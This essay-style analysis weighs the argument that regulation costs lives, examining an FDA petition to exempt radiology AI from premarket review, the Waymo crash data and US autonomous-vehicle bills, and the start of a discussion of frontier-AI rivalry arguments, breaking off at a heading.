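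The petition covered four types of software. Detection software marks places on a scan that may be abnormal, while diagnostic software assesses a lesion that might be cancer. A third type does both, and triage software alerts the radiologist to scans that look urgent. Under the proposal, a company with one cleared triage product could launch more triage products without a 510(k). A company with a cleared product of any of the other three types could do the same for all three. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* quotes the petition's reason for the broader rule, which is that the FDA's special requirements for those three types are "largely aligned".

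In exchange, companies would monitor their products after launch, keep the instructions available inside the software and sell only to sites that trained their users. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, stressed that the FDA could still audit companies and that the rules on complaints, injury reports and recalls would still apply. The proposal would therefore replace one control with others that the companies would mostly carry out themselves.

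The procedure favoured the petitioner, because such a petition counts as granted if the FDA does not answer within 180 days. Aguilar (2026), in *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor*, pointed out that the agency had until mid-April to answer, under an administration that had made big promises about deregulation. The FDA had also just chosen Rick Abramson, a former senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary, to head its digital health center. The FDA's answer shows no sign that his former employer influenced the outcome.

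### The argument from access

Harrison.ai repeated its case in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the denial. It cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033 and said AI assists in about 1% of American diagnostic radiology tasks. It argued that in rural areas a chest X-ray taken at night may go unread until much later, and signs of lung cancer or emphysema may be missed. It also said that "every month a comprehensive tool is delayed", patients in underserved communities go without help that is routine elsewhere.

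*The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion article by radiologist Keith Dreyer and neurologist Hillis of Massachusetts General Hospital, cites a review which found that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union but only 8% in the United States. Another review found that the FDA had authorized just one of 26 digital pathology devices sold in Europe and Britain. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can report 124 findings abroad, but the FDA has authorized it for only five.

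Dreyer and Hillis disclosed ties to Harrison.ai through "board service and collaborative research". The petition had taken its chart of the gap from a talk Dreyer gave to an FDA committee in 2024. So regulators who heard about the gap from the company and then from two Harvard doctors were not hearing from independent sources. The device counts may well be right anyway, and anyone can check them against public lists.

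The companies attribute the gap to American rules. Quibim, another radiology AI vendor, told the FDA that these rules push makers to seek clearance for one finding at a time, although a radiologist looks at the whole image. Part of the reason is the evidence the FDA expects. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software so that the agency can see whether it improves their reading. Such a study needs enough examples of each condition, which makes it expensive for a tool that looks for more than a hundred conditions, some of them rare. Harrison.ai said in its petition that an exemption would let makers choose to study many findings at once.

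### What radiologists and rival companies told the FDA

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them against the petition, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, looked at 20 of them and found a more even split, with six in favour, six against and eight in favour on conditions. Harrison.ai overstated the agreement when it wrote afterwards that the commenters broadly agreed that the gap is real and that patients suffer for it. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, told the FDA that the present framework "is working" and filters out algorithms that could harm patients, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

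The Radiological Society of North America conceded that the petition identified "legitimate challenges", but opposed the exemption. RSNA (2026) argued that radiology AI can fail unnoticed, because software that misses a tumour produces a normal-looking result, whereas a broken scanner is obvious. RSNA also objected to treating a good record on one product as evidence that the next will work, since a model's performance on mammograms is little guide to how well another model finds lung nodules. It agreed with the industry that rules against changing a model after clearance may make it less safe as patients and scanners change.

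The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor flatly opposed the petition, but passed on its members' worries and listed ten changes to make if the FDA granted it. Members feared that a company might seek an easy first clearance in order to get the exemption for harder products. The college therefore wanted the exemption to require a relevant earlier clearance, so that clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays would not exempt software that reads three-dimensional CT scans. It also noted that the public learns about these devices mainly from the summaries that come with a 510(k), and exempt products would no longer have them.

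Its most practical objection was that if the FDA did less testing, hospitals would have to do more, and nobody pays them for it. A large hospital might manage, but a small community practice would have to rely on the maker's claims. The access argument is largely about such practices, so a reform meant to help rural patients could give them the least-tested tools.

Nearly everyone who commented had something to gain or lose. Lunit, a vendor that supported the petition, praised it for keeping out "unproven manufacturers" while letting established companies move fast. Established companies would have avoided the 510(k) for later products, while newcomers would still have needed one for their first, an advantage like the one Yandle's bootleggers had. RevealDx, a vendor that had won a clearance that February, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely. Its concern may have been for patients,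 or about competitors avoiding a cost it had just paid. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to limit exempt products to clinics that join a national registry of AI performance, and gave its own registry as an example. An independent registry is still a good idea, because it could catch failures that neither the maker nor a single clinic would notice.

### Why the FDA said no

When the FDA decides whether to exempt a type of device, it generally considers four things: whether the devices have a history of misleading claims or inherent risks; whether people know well enough what makes them safe and effective; whether users would notice a dangerous change before it hurt anyone, or such changes would add little risk; and whether a change could put the device in a different class. In a 16-page letter dated April 1, 2026, the agency accepted none of the petition's arguments as grounds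 for an exemption.

Harrison.ai's central premise was that a company that has obtained one clearance can be trusted with similar products. The FDA answered that holding a clearance may not even show that the company has experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device. It also said that a detection tool and a tool that scores a suspicious spot need different tests, so skill at one does not establish skill at the other. The FDA wrote that the petition had provided no evidence to the contrary. The premise would be much stronger if experienced makers' later submissions contained far fewer serious faults than first submissions.

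The FDA reviewed all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, and found that it had put every one on hold while the maker answered questions. Carey reports that the reasons in each case included deficiencies in the maker's performance testing or its results, and that many of these makers had an earlier authorization.

Harrison.ai thinks the same figure supports its side. If every application fails at first, including those from experienced companies, perhaps the FDA's expectations are unreasonable or unclear. (The company wrote that testing was the problem "in most cases", a weaker claim than the one Carey reports.) The figure doesn't show which explanation is right. It covers only devices that the FDA later cleared, so the answer depends on what companies did during the hold. Those that corrected a flawed test or withdrew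 an unsupported claim made their products safer, while those that only rewrote their paperwork lost several months and helped nobody. The FDA could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often each of these happened. The agency is right on the narrower point, because the holds give no reason to think that a company learns from one clearance how to satisfy the FDA the next time.

The petition also claimed that radiologists can readily detect changes that make the software unsafe, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this claim, using a screening mammogram as an example. When the software marks a suspicious area, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether it is right. For an individual patient, an error may become clear only after a wrong diagnosis has caused harm. Radiologists do catch many errors, but the exemption depends on whether they would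 catch a dangerous change before it caused harm.

The petition also argued that these devices have produced few reports of injury. The FDA replied that false positives and similar failures do not appear in the records as adverse events, and that its own review may be one reason there have been so few recalls and injuries (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The American College of Radiology explained that such failures go unreported because a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes the correct finding in the patient's report and moves on to the next scan without notifying a federal database. A 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA considered its monitoring of devices on the market "inadequate", according to STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices*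 (2026).

Harrison.ai still uses this kind of evidence. It announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (November 2026) that it had processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious disasters but is weak evidence about missed cancers, because patients may never learn that a scan showed a tumour if both the software and the radiologist overlooked it.

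The agency's last major objection was to the promised monitoring. Each company would have judged its own device's risk, written a monitoring plan to match and decided how to respond to problems, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate these plans. The FDA called this contrary to the statute and to public health. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency also argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the FDA had no legal power to grant it. The monitoring objection seems to me the easiest to address, since a revised petition could have proposed that the FDA or an independent registry approve each plan before launch. That would also have brought back some of the delay the company wanted to avoid.

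### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA suggested that makers could achieve some of their aims with a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* that a company using a PCCP describes in its application the changes it plans to make later, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it might retrain its software on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as accuracy on an agreed test does not fall.

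This answers well one industry complaint, Lunit's objection to repeating the 510(k) process for "every minor software update or new lesion type". Minor updates are a poor example, because the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the plans as a way to avoid new submissions for significant changes. When a maker can foresee significant changes, a plan removes the need to repeat the process, but a regulator still checks how the maker will test them.

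A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does much less for a company that wants to add a hundred findings to its tool. Harrison.ai argues that the real obstacle is the evidence the FDA requires for such a tool, and that the maker must supply it with or without a plan. Few companies have used PCCPs so far. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized between April and June 2026, Innolitics found a reference to a PCCP in the records of only 12. RSNA wants the FDA to make the plans mandatory and to let radiologists report problems directly. These changes would make PCCPs, now a convenience for makers, a stronger form of oversight.

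Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of studies with radiologists, arguing that clinicians routinely check the AI's output. The American College of Radiology partly agrees, and suggested that studies of whether software improves a radiologist's reading may matter less if only qualified readers use it. I find this proposal the weakest part of the company's programme, because doctors in several trials made poor use of accurate advice. A test of the software alone can therefore miss the results patients actually get. The company's request to count good data from abroad is much stronger. If British and Australian hospitals have already used a tool on large numbers of patients, ignoring their records wastes evidence that an American trial would take years to collect.

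### What would show that patients lost out?

A difference in the number of products does not by itself show a difference in patients' health. The ophthalmology figures could mean that the FDA is too strict, that Europe is too lax, or that many makers never applied in the United States. The approval process also doesn't fully explain why AI is used so little. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, by Carey's count, yet Harrison.ai puts AI's share of diagnostic tasks at about 1%. Part of the reason must be that some hospitals don't buy the tools or can't afford to validate them, which faster clearance would not change.

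The need for help is better documented. Medicare outpatients waited roughly twice as long to have their scans read in 2024 as in 2022, according to a health policy institute that Harrison.ai cites. Harrison.ai's software for drafting reports, which the FDA has not cleared, cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In the company's internal tests, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. If independent researchers find similar results in ordinary hospitals, a long delay would do real harm. But neither the company's reply to the denial nor the article by Dreyer and Hillis estimates how many Americans were diagnosed late because a product was unavailable.

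Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* gives a median of 170.5 days, or about 5.6 months, from receipt to decision for ordinary 510(k)s. We can use this delay in the earlier harm comparison. If one product in ten has a serious defect that review would catch, review is worth the wait when such a defect does more harm than a sound product would prevent in about 50 months. If one in three has such a defect, the threshold falls to about 11 months. The calculation leaves out the time a maker spends on studies before applying, which may be longer than the review itself.

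Harrison.ai is in a good position to supply the missing half of the comparison. Half of Australia's radiologists have access to its software, so researchers could compare how early doctors find lung cancer at clinics that adopted it and at similar clinics that did not. The company has also sensibly asked the FDA to record when a maker removes findings from a product in response to the agency's comments. The FDA counts withdrawn and rejected applications but does not systematically track these removals. Such a record would show how many of the 119 chest X-ray findings are missing because of the regulator and how many because of the company's choice of what to submit.

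The opponents' evidence is also incomplete. RSNA and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging warned of harm to patients without estimating how many patients the current review protects. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) gives the best historical example, older software for reading mammograms that clinics widely adopted before anyone had shown that it helped women. Later studies found more recalls and false positives without a clear reduction in deaths, and a large analysis found no improvement in cancer detection. This is a strong reason not to trust accuracy figures. However, the FDA had approved the first of those systems in 1998, so premarket review did not prevent the mistake. The same comment cites a 2025 analysis in which many AI devices that the FDA had cleared lacked robust testing in outside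 hospitals. These findings support better evidence before launch and better monitoring afterwards. They also make it harder to believe that the existing 510(k) process filters out bad products as reliably as the Coalition for Health AI claims.

The dispute has since moved to generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it, in a paper prepared by Abramson's center. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and hand American leadership to competitors. It added that the calibration could be wrong "in either direction", a fairer statement of the problem than the petition's supporters usually gave.

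### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The European dispute was about which of two lists medical devices belong on. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Makers of high-risk AI under these laws must meet the Act's requirements directly, such as those on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Section B covers products such as cars, aircraft and trains. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the older product laws.

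Device makers wanted to move from Section A to Section B. They argued that the medical device regulations already demand much of what the Act demands, and that paying for the same work twice would keep useful products from patients. The move would have replaced duties that had a fixed starting date with rules the EU had yet to write. Groups of doctors, medical students and health campaigners opposed it. Doctors also have an interest, because when a maker documents less, the people who use the device are left with more of the checking and perhaps more of the blame.

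The complaint about duplication is partly sound. Both laws require a system for managing quality and risk, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, and making a company describe the same process in two sets of terms does not improve safety. But the Act already lets makers combine much of this work. They can keep a single set of technical documents, build the new duties into their existing quality system and have the same outside body assess compliance with both laws. The Act also requires some things that the device regulations do not spell out, such as training data that represent the people on whom doctors will use the product. An estimate that compliance costs, for example, €600,000 would be evidence of duplication only if it excluded what device law already requires and what the Act newly adds.

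In May 2026 EU negotiators decided not to exempt medical devices in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, but they delayed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025, part of a revision of the medical device regulations, would move medical devices to Section B. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it.

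When the negotiators decided, the high-risk duties did not yet apply to any device, so any claim that those duties kept products from patients was a forecast. The makers could still have supported it, for example by naming products they had cancelled or launched elsewhere because of the Act and showing that they had recorded those reasons at the time. In the American petition, Harrison.ai held up Europe as the place where patients already had the tools, which makes such a forecast harder to judge. Europe's lead dates from before the Act's duties for medical devices applied, and after August 2028 it will be possible to see whether that lead shrinks.

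## Do rules on self-driving cars cost lives?

More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Companies that build self-driving cars argue that their product would prevent many such deaths, and that rules keeping it off the road therefore kill people. The evidence that AI reduces harm is much stronger for driving than for medicine, because one company's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company must report its crashes to the government. It is less clear that other companies' cars are as safe, or that the disputed rules have delayed the safe ones.

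### The argument in Congress

Jeff Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Uber, Ford and General Motors. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), he told the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4 that roads are dangerous largely because of "the deficiencies of human drivers", and that the country "does not need to accept this status quo". Self-driving cars do not get drunk, tired or distracted. He asked for a federal framework to speed their deployment, and warned that China would otherwise take the lead.

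Some of the numbers in the testimony are projections. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by technology companies, estimated that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with autonomous vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and that replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Ten times as many vehicles would have saved only about three times as many lives, so the group presumably assumed that the first vehicles would replace unusually dangerous drivers. Nothing ensures that those drivers would switch first, though robotaxis may well replace some drunk drivers on weekend nights.

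Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, disputed at the same hearing that caution kills people. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted his view that people are dying "because we are careless about the safety generally" (Cantwell, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*). Her example was automatic emergency braking, which she credited with 60% fewer injuries from rear collisions. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that without regulation carmakers usually sell life-saving equipment as an extra. Cantwell and the Center cited the same status quo harm as Farrah, but as a reason for more rules on ordinary cars.

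### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The industry's bill in the House, the SELF DRIVE Act, relies on preemption, meaning federal law would override state law. Under the January draft, states could not prohibit the sale of a self-driving vehicle "if the manufacturer develops a safety case", according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Companies would certify their own safety cases. Cantwell recalled Farrah saying at the hearing that he did not believe in preempting states, which is hard to reconcile with his association's support for the bill. Smith had read many versions of preemption clauses and found the intent of every one unclear.

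The bill would also let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and other manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Federal standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a car without these controls needs an exemption. Each maker may sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. A separate draft by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the cap to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

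These controls slow companies to very different degrees. The exemption cap limits companies such as Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. It did not hold back Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because Waymo built its record in cars that have both. A local ban stops every company, and Washington, DC, still has no driverless taxis. A council committee blocked a bill to allow them on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

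A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive. The full committee did not include the act among the 16 bills it approved in May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported in June that committee leaders still hoped to attach it to the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transportation bill that has not become law either. After Democrats made gains in November's elections, Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the House transportation committee, said Democrats would not restart the transportation bill from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before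 the session ends in early January.

The transportation bill, which passed in committee by 62 votes to 2, has its own rules for driverless trucks and buses. Makers would have to show in a safety case that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, under a standard that the Transportation Department would write within two years. The bill would also make crash reporting permanent and require a person on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. Wilson reports that reform advocates think it would allow a rapid rollout of "untested" vehicles. That description leaves out the safety case, although the makers would do the testing themselves.

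### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The main results for crashes that injured anyone follow.

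| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
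| All injury crashes, including other types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were involved in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo uses exact statistical methods to calculate its 95% confidence intervals. A simpler calculation, which ignores uncertainty in the human rate, gives a reduction of between 79% and 85% for all injury crashes and between 85% and 99% for the serious ones. The range for serious crashes is wider because there were only three.

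Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters a lot because its own injury rate varies little between cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one between two cars that swerved to avoid it. Police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

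Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but that explains very little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

The best independent check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit. Its researchers read 736 reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and quotes the institute's president, David Harkey,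 who called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. This probably explains why rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

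The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there, according to Carrier Management (2026), while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses counted different kinds of crashes over different years, and Waymo's weighting for riskier streets may account for some of the gap. Both found fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in San Francisco, but the size of the benefit in any one city is uncertain.

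### Other companies' records

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Farrah testified that the association's members had driven 145 million autonomous miles, but every measured crash rate in the testimony's safety section also comes from Waymo.

Tesla publishes crash figures for its driver-assistance software, which a person must supervise, so the figures describe the car and the driver together. Cantwell cited a NHTSA report that linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, but Farrah had already testified that driver assistance is not autonomous driving. The distinction is fair, so neither Tesla's Autopilot failures nor Waymo's success is good evidence of how safe the other company's driverless cars are.

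Self-driving car companies can differ a lot, and a rule for the whole industry has to work for companies like Cruise, once General Motors' robotaxi company, as well as for Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash.

### How many miles would prove that the cars kill fewer people?

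Deaths are so rare that even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to settle the question directly. A system that causes *r* deaths per mile has an *e*^(−*rN*) chance of driving *N* miles without a death. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than people, a system must drive so many miles without a death that one exactly as deadly as people would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same. *N* must therefore exceed ln(20) / *r*, or roughly 3 / *r*, where *r* is the death rate for human drivers.

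Traffic crashes killed about 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven in 2024, so the test would require 250 million miles without a death. The rate fell to about 1.1 in 2025, which raises the requirement to 272 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo has driven. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another driver hit him or her. Neither Waymo appears to have been at fault, but every death counts in the test regardless of fault, and each one raises the required distance.

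| Deaths so far | Miles needed if people's rate is 1.2 | Miles needed if it is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 272 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 431 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 572 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 705 million |

Waymo counts only three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. At the national rate, about three people would die over the same distance, so the deaths alone are weak evidence either way. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes rural highways. It also counts a death once even if two vehicles were involved, which makes it a harsh standard for a single fleet.

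Injury crashes are a much better guide than deaths for now, because the gap between 182 and 1,023 is too large to be luck. Deaths should fall too if the cars avoid the intersection and pedestrian crashes that kill people. But a rare software failure at high speed could still kill several people without any earlier sign in the injury figures, and only more miles of driving can show how likely that is.

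### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Advocates of automation often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a 2015 NHTSA summary of about 5,500 crashes. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure before the impact, and attributed 94% of these reasons to drivers. NHTSA warned in the summary that the critical reason is not necessarily the cause. If a driver brakes too late at a badly marked junction, the crash counts toward the 94%, even though better markings might have prevented it.

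Even if human error did cause 94% of crashes, replacing drivers with software would not cut crashes by 94%. Software makes mistakes that people don't, and people avoid many crashes that never enter the statistics. IIHS researchers estimated in 2020 that cars that saw better than people and never became impaired would prevent only about a third of crashes, unless their makers also programmed them to put caution before speed. Waymo's measured crash rates are much better than that estimate, and they are a far stronger argument than the 94% figure.

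Farrah's testimony does not use the 94% figure but makes a similar unsupported inference. It calls human behaviour "overwhelmingly the most common factor" in fatal accidents and cites NHTSA's finding that more than 55% of people injured or killed tested positive for alcohol or another drug. A positive test does not show that the drug caused the crash.

### RAND's case for early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, published the best-known numbers for the lives-saved argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Over the long term, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives under every set of assumptions they tried, in some cases more than half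 a million.

Hardly any of the half a million lives saved over 30 years would be saved by the first cars. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, those cars save 400 lives a year. Half a million lives over 30 years is an average of almost 17,000 a year. Early release could save that many only if it made the cars take over much of the driving and become far safer, both much sooner than they otherwise would. The largest totals therefore depend on the assumption that the cars improve because they are driven on public roads.

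Critics can reply that companies also learn from simulation and from test drives with a human ready to take over, as Waymo did for years. The more they learn this way, the fewer deaths a delay causes. Deaths early in the rollout might also turn the public against the technology. If that set the rollout back by several years, early release could cause more deaths than it prevented. RAND's totals don't include this possibility.

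A regulator would also have trouble applying the 10% threshold. If it compared death rates, a company's cars would have to drive more than 50 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they are 10% safer. That is roughly 200 times as far as Waymo has driven. If it compared injury crashes instead, about 150 million miles might be enough, but that is still far more than a new company could drive before release. In practice, the policy would require the regulator to trust the company's own predictions.

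Waymo does not need RAND's argument, because its 82% reduction in injury crashes would satisfy even a regulator who insisted on 75%. A 10% threshold would instead benefit companies with weaker safety records or none.

### Who gains from the rules

Drivers' unions have an obvious interest in slowing robotaxis. Cantwell said that the California Teamsters had called for a ban on Waymo. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that activists and council members in Washington, DC, debated both job losses and public safety. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the final version of the failed bill would have given rideshare drivers the right to organize and limited each operator to 200 vehicles. Job losses are a real harm, and a council may reasonably consider them. But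 a limit on vehicles protects drivers' incomes whether or not the vehicles are safe, so the unions' safety claims need separate evidence.

Trial lawyers have an interest too. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls them the biggest obstacle to safer cars because they profit from injuries. Fewer crashes would mean fewer clients, but after a crash with a Waymo car they could sue Alphabet, which is much richer than most drivers. Waymo gains from keeping disputes out of court. Cantwell objected that its terms of service require riders to use arbitration, and Smith replied that arbitration is often secret, so information about injuries does not come out.

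The established companies mostly side with the industry. Uber and Lyft, whose human drivers robotaxis would replace, belong to Farrah's association, as do several large carmakers. Waymo could meet a demanding safety-case rule more easily than a newcomer, so it might profit from strict regulation, as Yandle's bootleggers did. Farrah's testimony also lists organizations of blind and disabled people as allies. Their members want to travel independently, which is a good reason to support the cars even if the safety benefit turns out smaller than Waymo reports.

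San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy. In July 2026, after robotaxis disrupted traffic on July 4 and malfunctioned during a power outage, he backed a federal bill to control them, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reports that the bill would set standard procedures for cars that meet emergency crews. Lurie's complaint deserves more weight because he had previously supported Waymo's growth. Waymo's crash figures don't cover this problem, since a car can block a fire engine without hitting anyone.

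### Deployment, reporting and review

There is a strong case for allowing Waymo's cars on the kind of streets they already serve. Judging by Waymo's average, a ban in a new city where a similar fleet would drive 20 million miles a year would allow about 60 injury crashes a year that the cars would have avoided, four of them serious. This assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces one that a person would have driven. The true number is lower if passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, or if the cars drive many miles empty between fares. Even so, a city that keeps Waymo out on safety grounds, or requires a human driver in each of its cars, needs evidence of some danger that doesn't show up in the crash data.

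The same data are a reason to keep crash reporting and extend it. Waymo's comparison depends on reports that NHTSA requires companies to file, and IIHS relied on them too. IIHS also concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. If every company also had to publish its driverless mileage, researchers could calculate crash rates for all of them, as they now can only for Waymo, without delaying any car's deployment.

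Waymo's record does not justify weaker review of other companies, and review need not take long. If a new company's cars were as safe as Waymo's, the company would have about a 98% chance of showing within three million miles that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. A fleet of 200 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in under five months. The limit in the Washington bill would therefore be a reasonable first stage if the city raised it for companies that passed review, but a permanent limit would keep safe cars off the road.

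The SELF DRIVE Act would instead stop states from banning the cars of any manufacturer with a safety case. That could work if federal officials examined each safety case closely, which Smith told the Senate takes competent and well-resourced people. NHTSA has lost a quarter of its staff, according to Cantwell, and at one point in 2025 its automation office had four employees.

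## Is it dangerous to regulate AI companies when rivals would not slow down?

Frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, often oppose regulation by arguing that it would slow them down while a competitor, usually a Chinese one, built the same technology with weaker safeguards. OpenAI used this argument in March 2025, when it asked the Trump administration for protection from state AI laws. Nobody can check this predicted harm against records, as they can check claims about road deaths against crash reports.

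### The rivalry argument

The full argument has four premises.

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company or country does.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large say in how safe it is and what people use it for.
3. Some developers are more careful than others, or answer to better governments.
4. Binding rules slow the careful developers, because the careless ones ignore the rules or live beyond their reach.

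Therefore, binding rules make it more likely that a careless developer will lead, and the world is safer with fewer of them.

The concern about rivals is a good argument against a long halt by one country. If every American company stopped for five years and nobody else did, Chinese companies would probably take the lead, and American safety researchers would have little influence on the result. Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that people who fear a Chinese lead rarely say which capabilities they mean, how large the lead would be, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination.

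The argument is much weaker against a modest rule, because the fourth premise leaves out how much a rule would slow anyone. A requirement to publish a safety plan might take a few employees a few weeks to meet, whereas a ban on training larger models would stop the company's main work.

The danger also depends on whether the law applies to the rival. A California law on large AI developers applies to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, so it gives none of them a lead over the others. A company that opposes such a law because rivals wouldn't slow down therefore has to point to a competitor outside the law's jurisdiction, which in practice means China.

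### What the companies asked for in 2025

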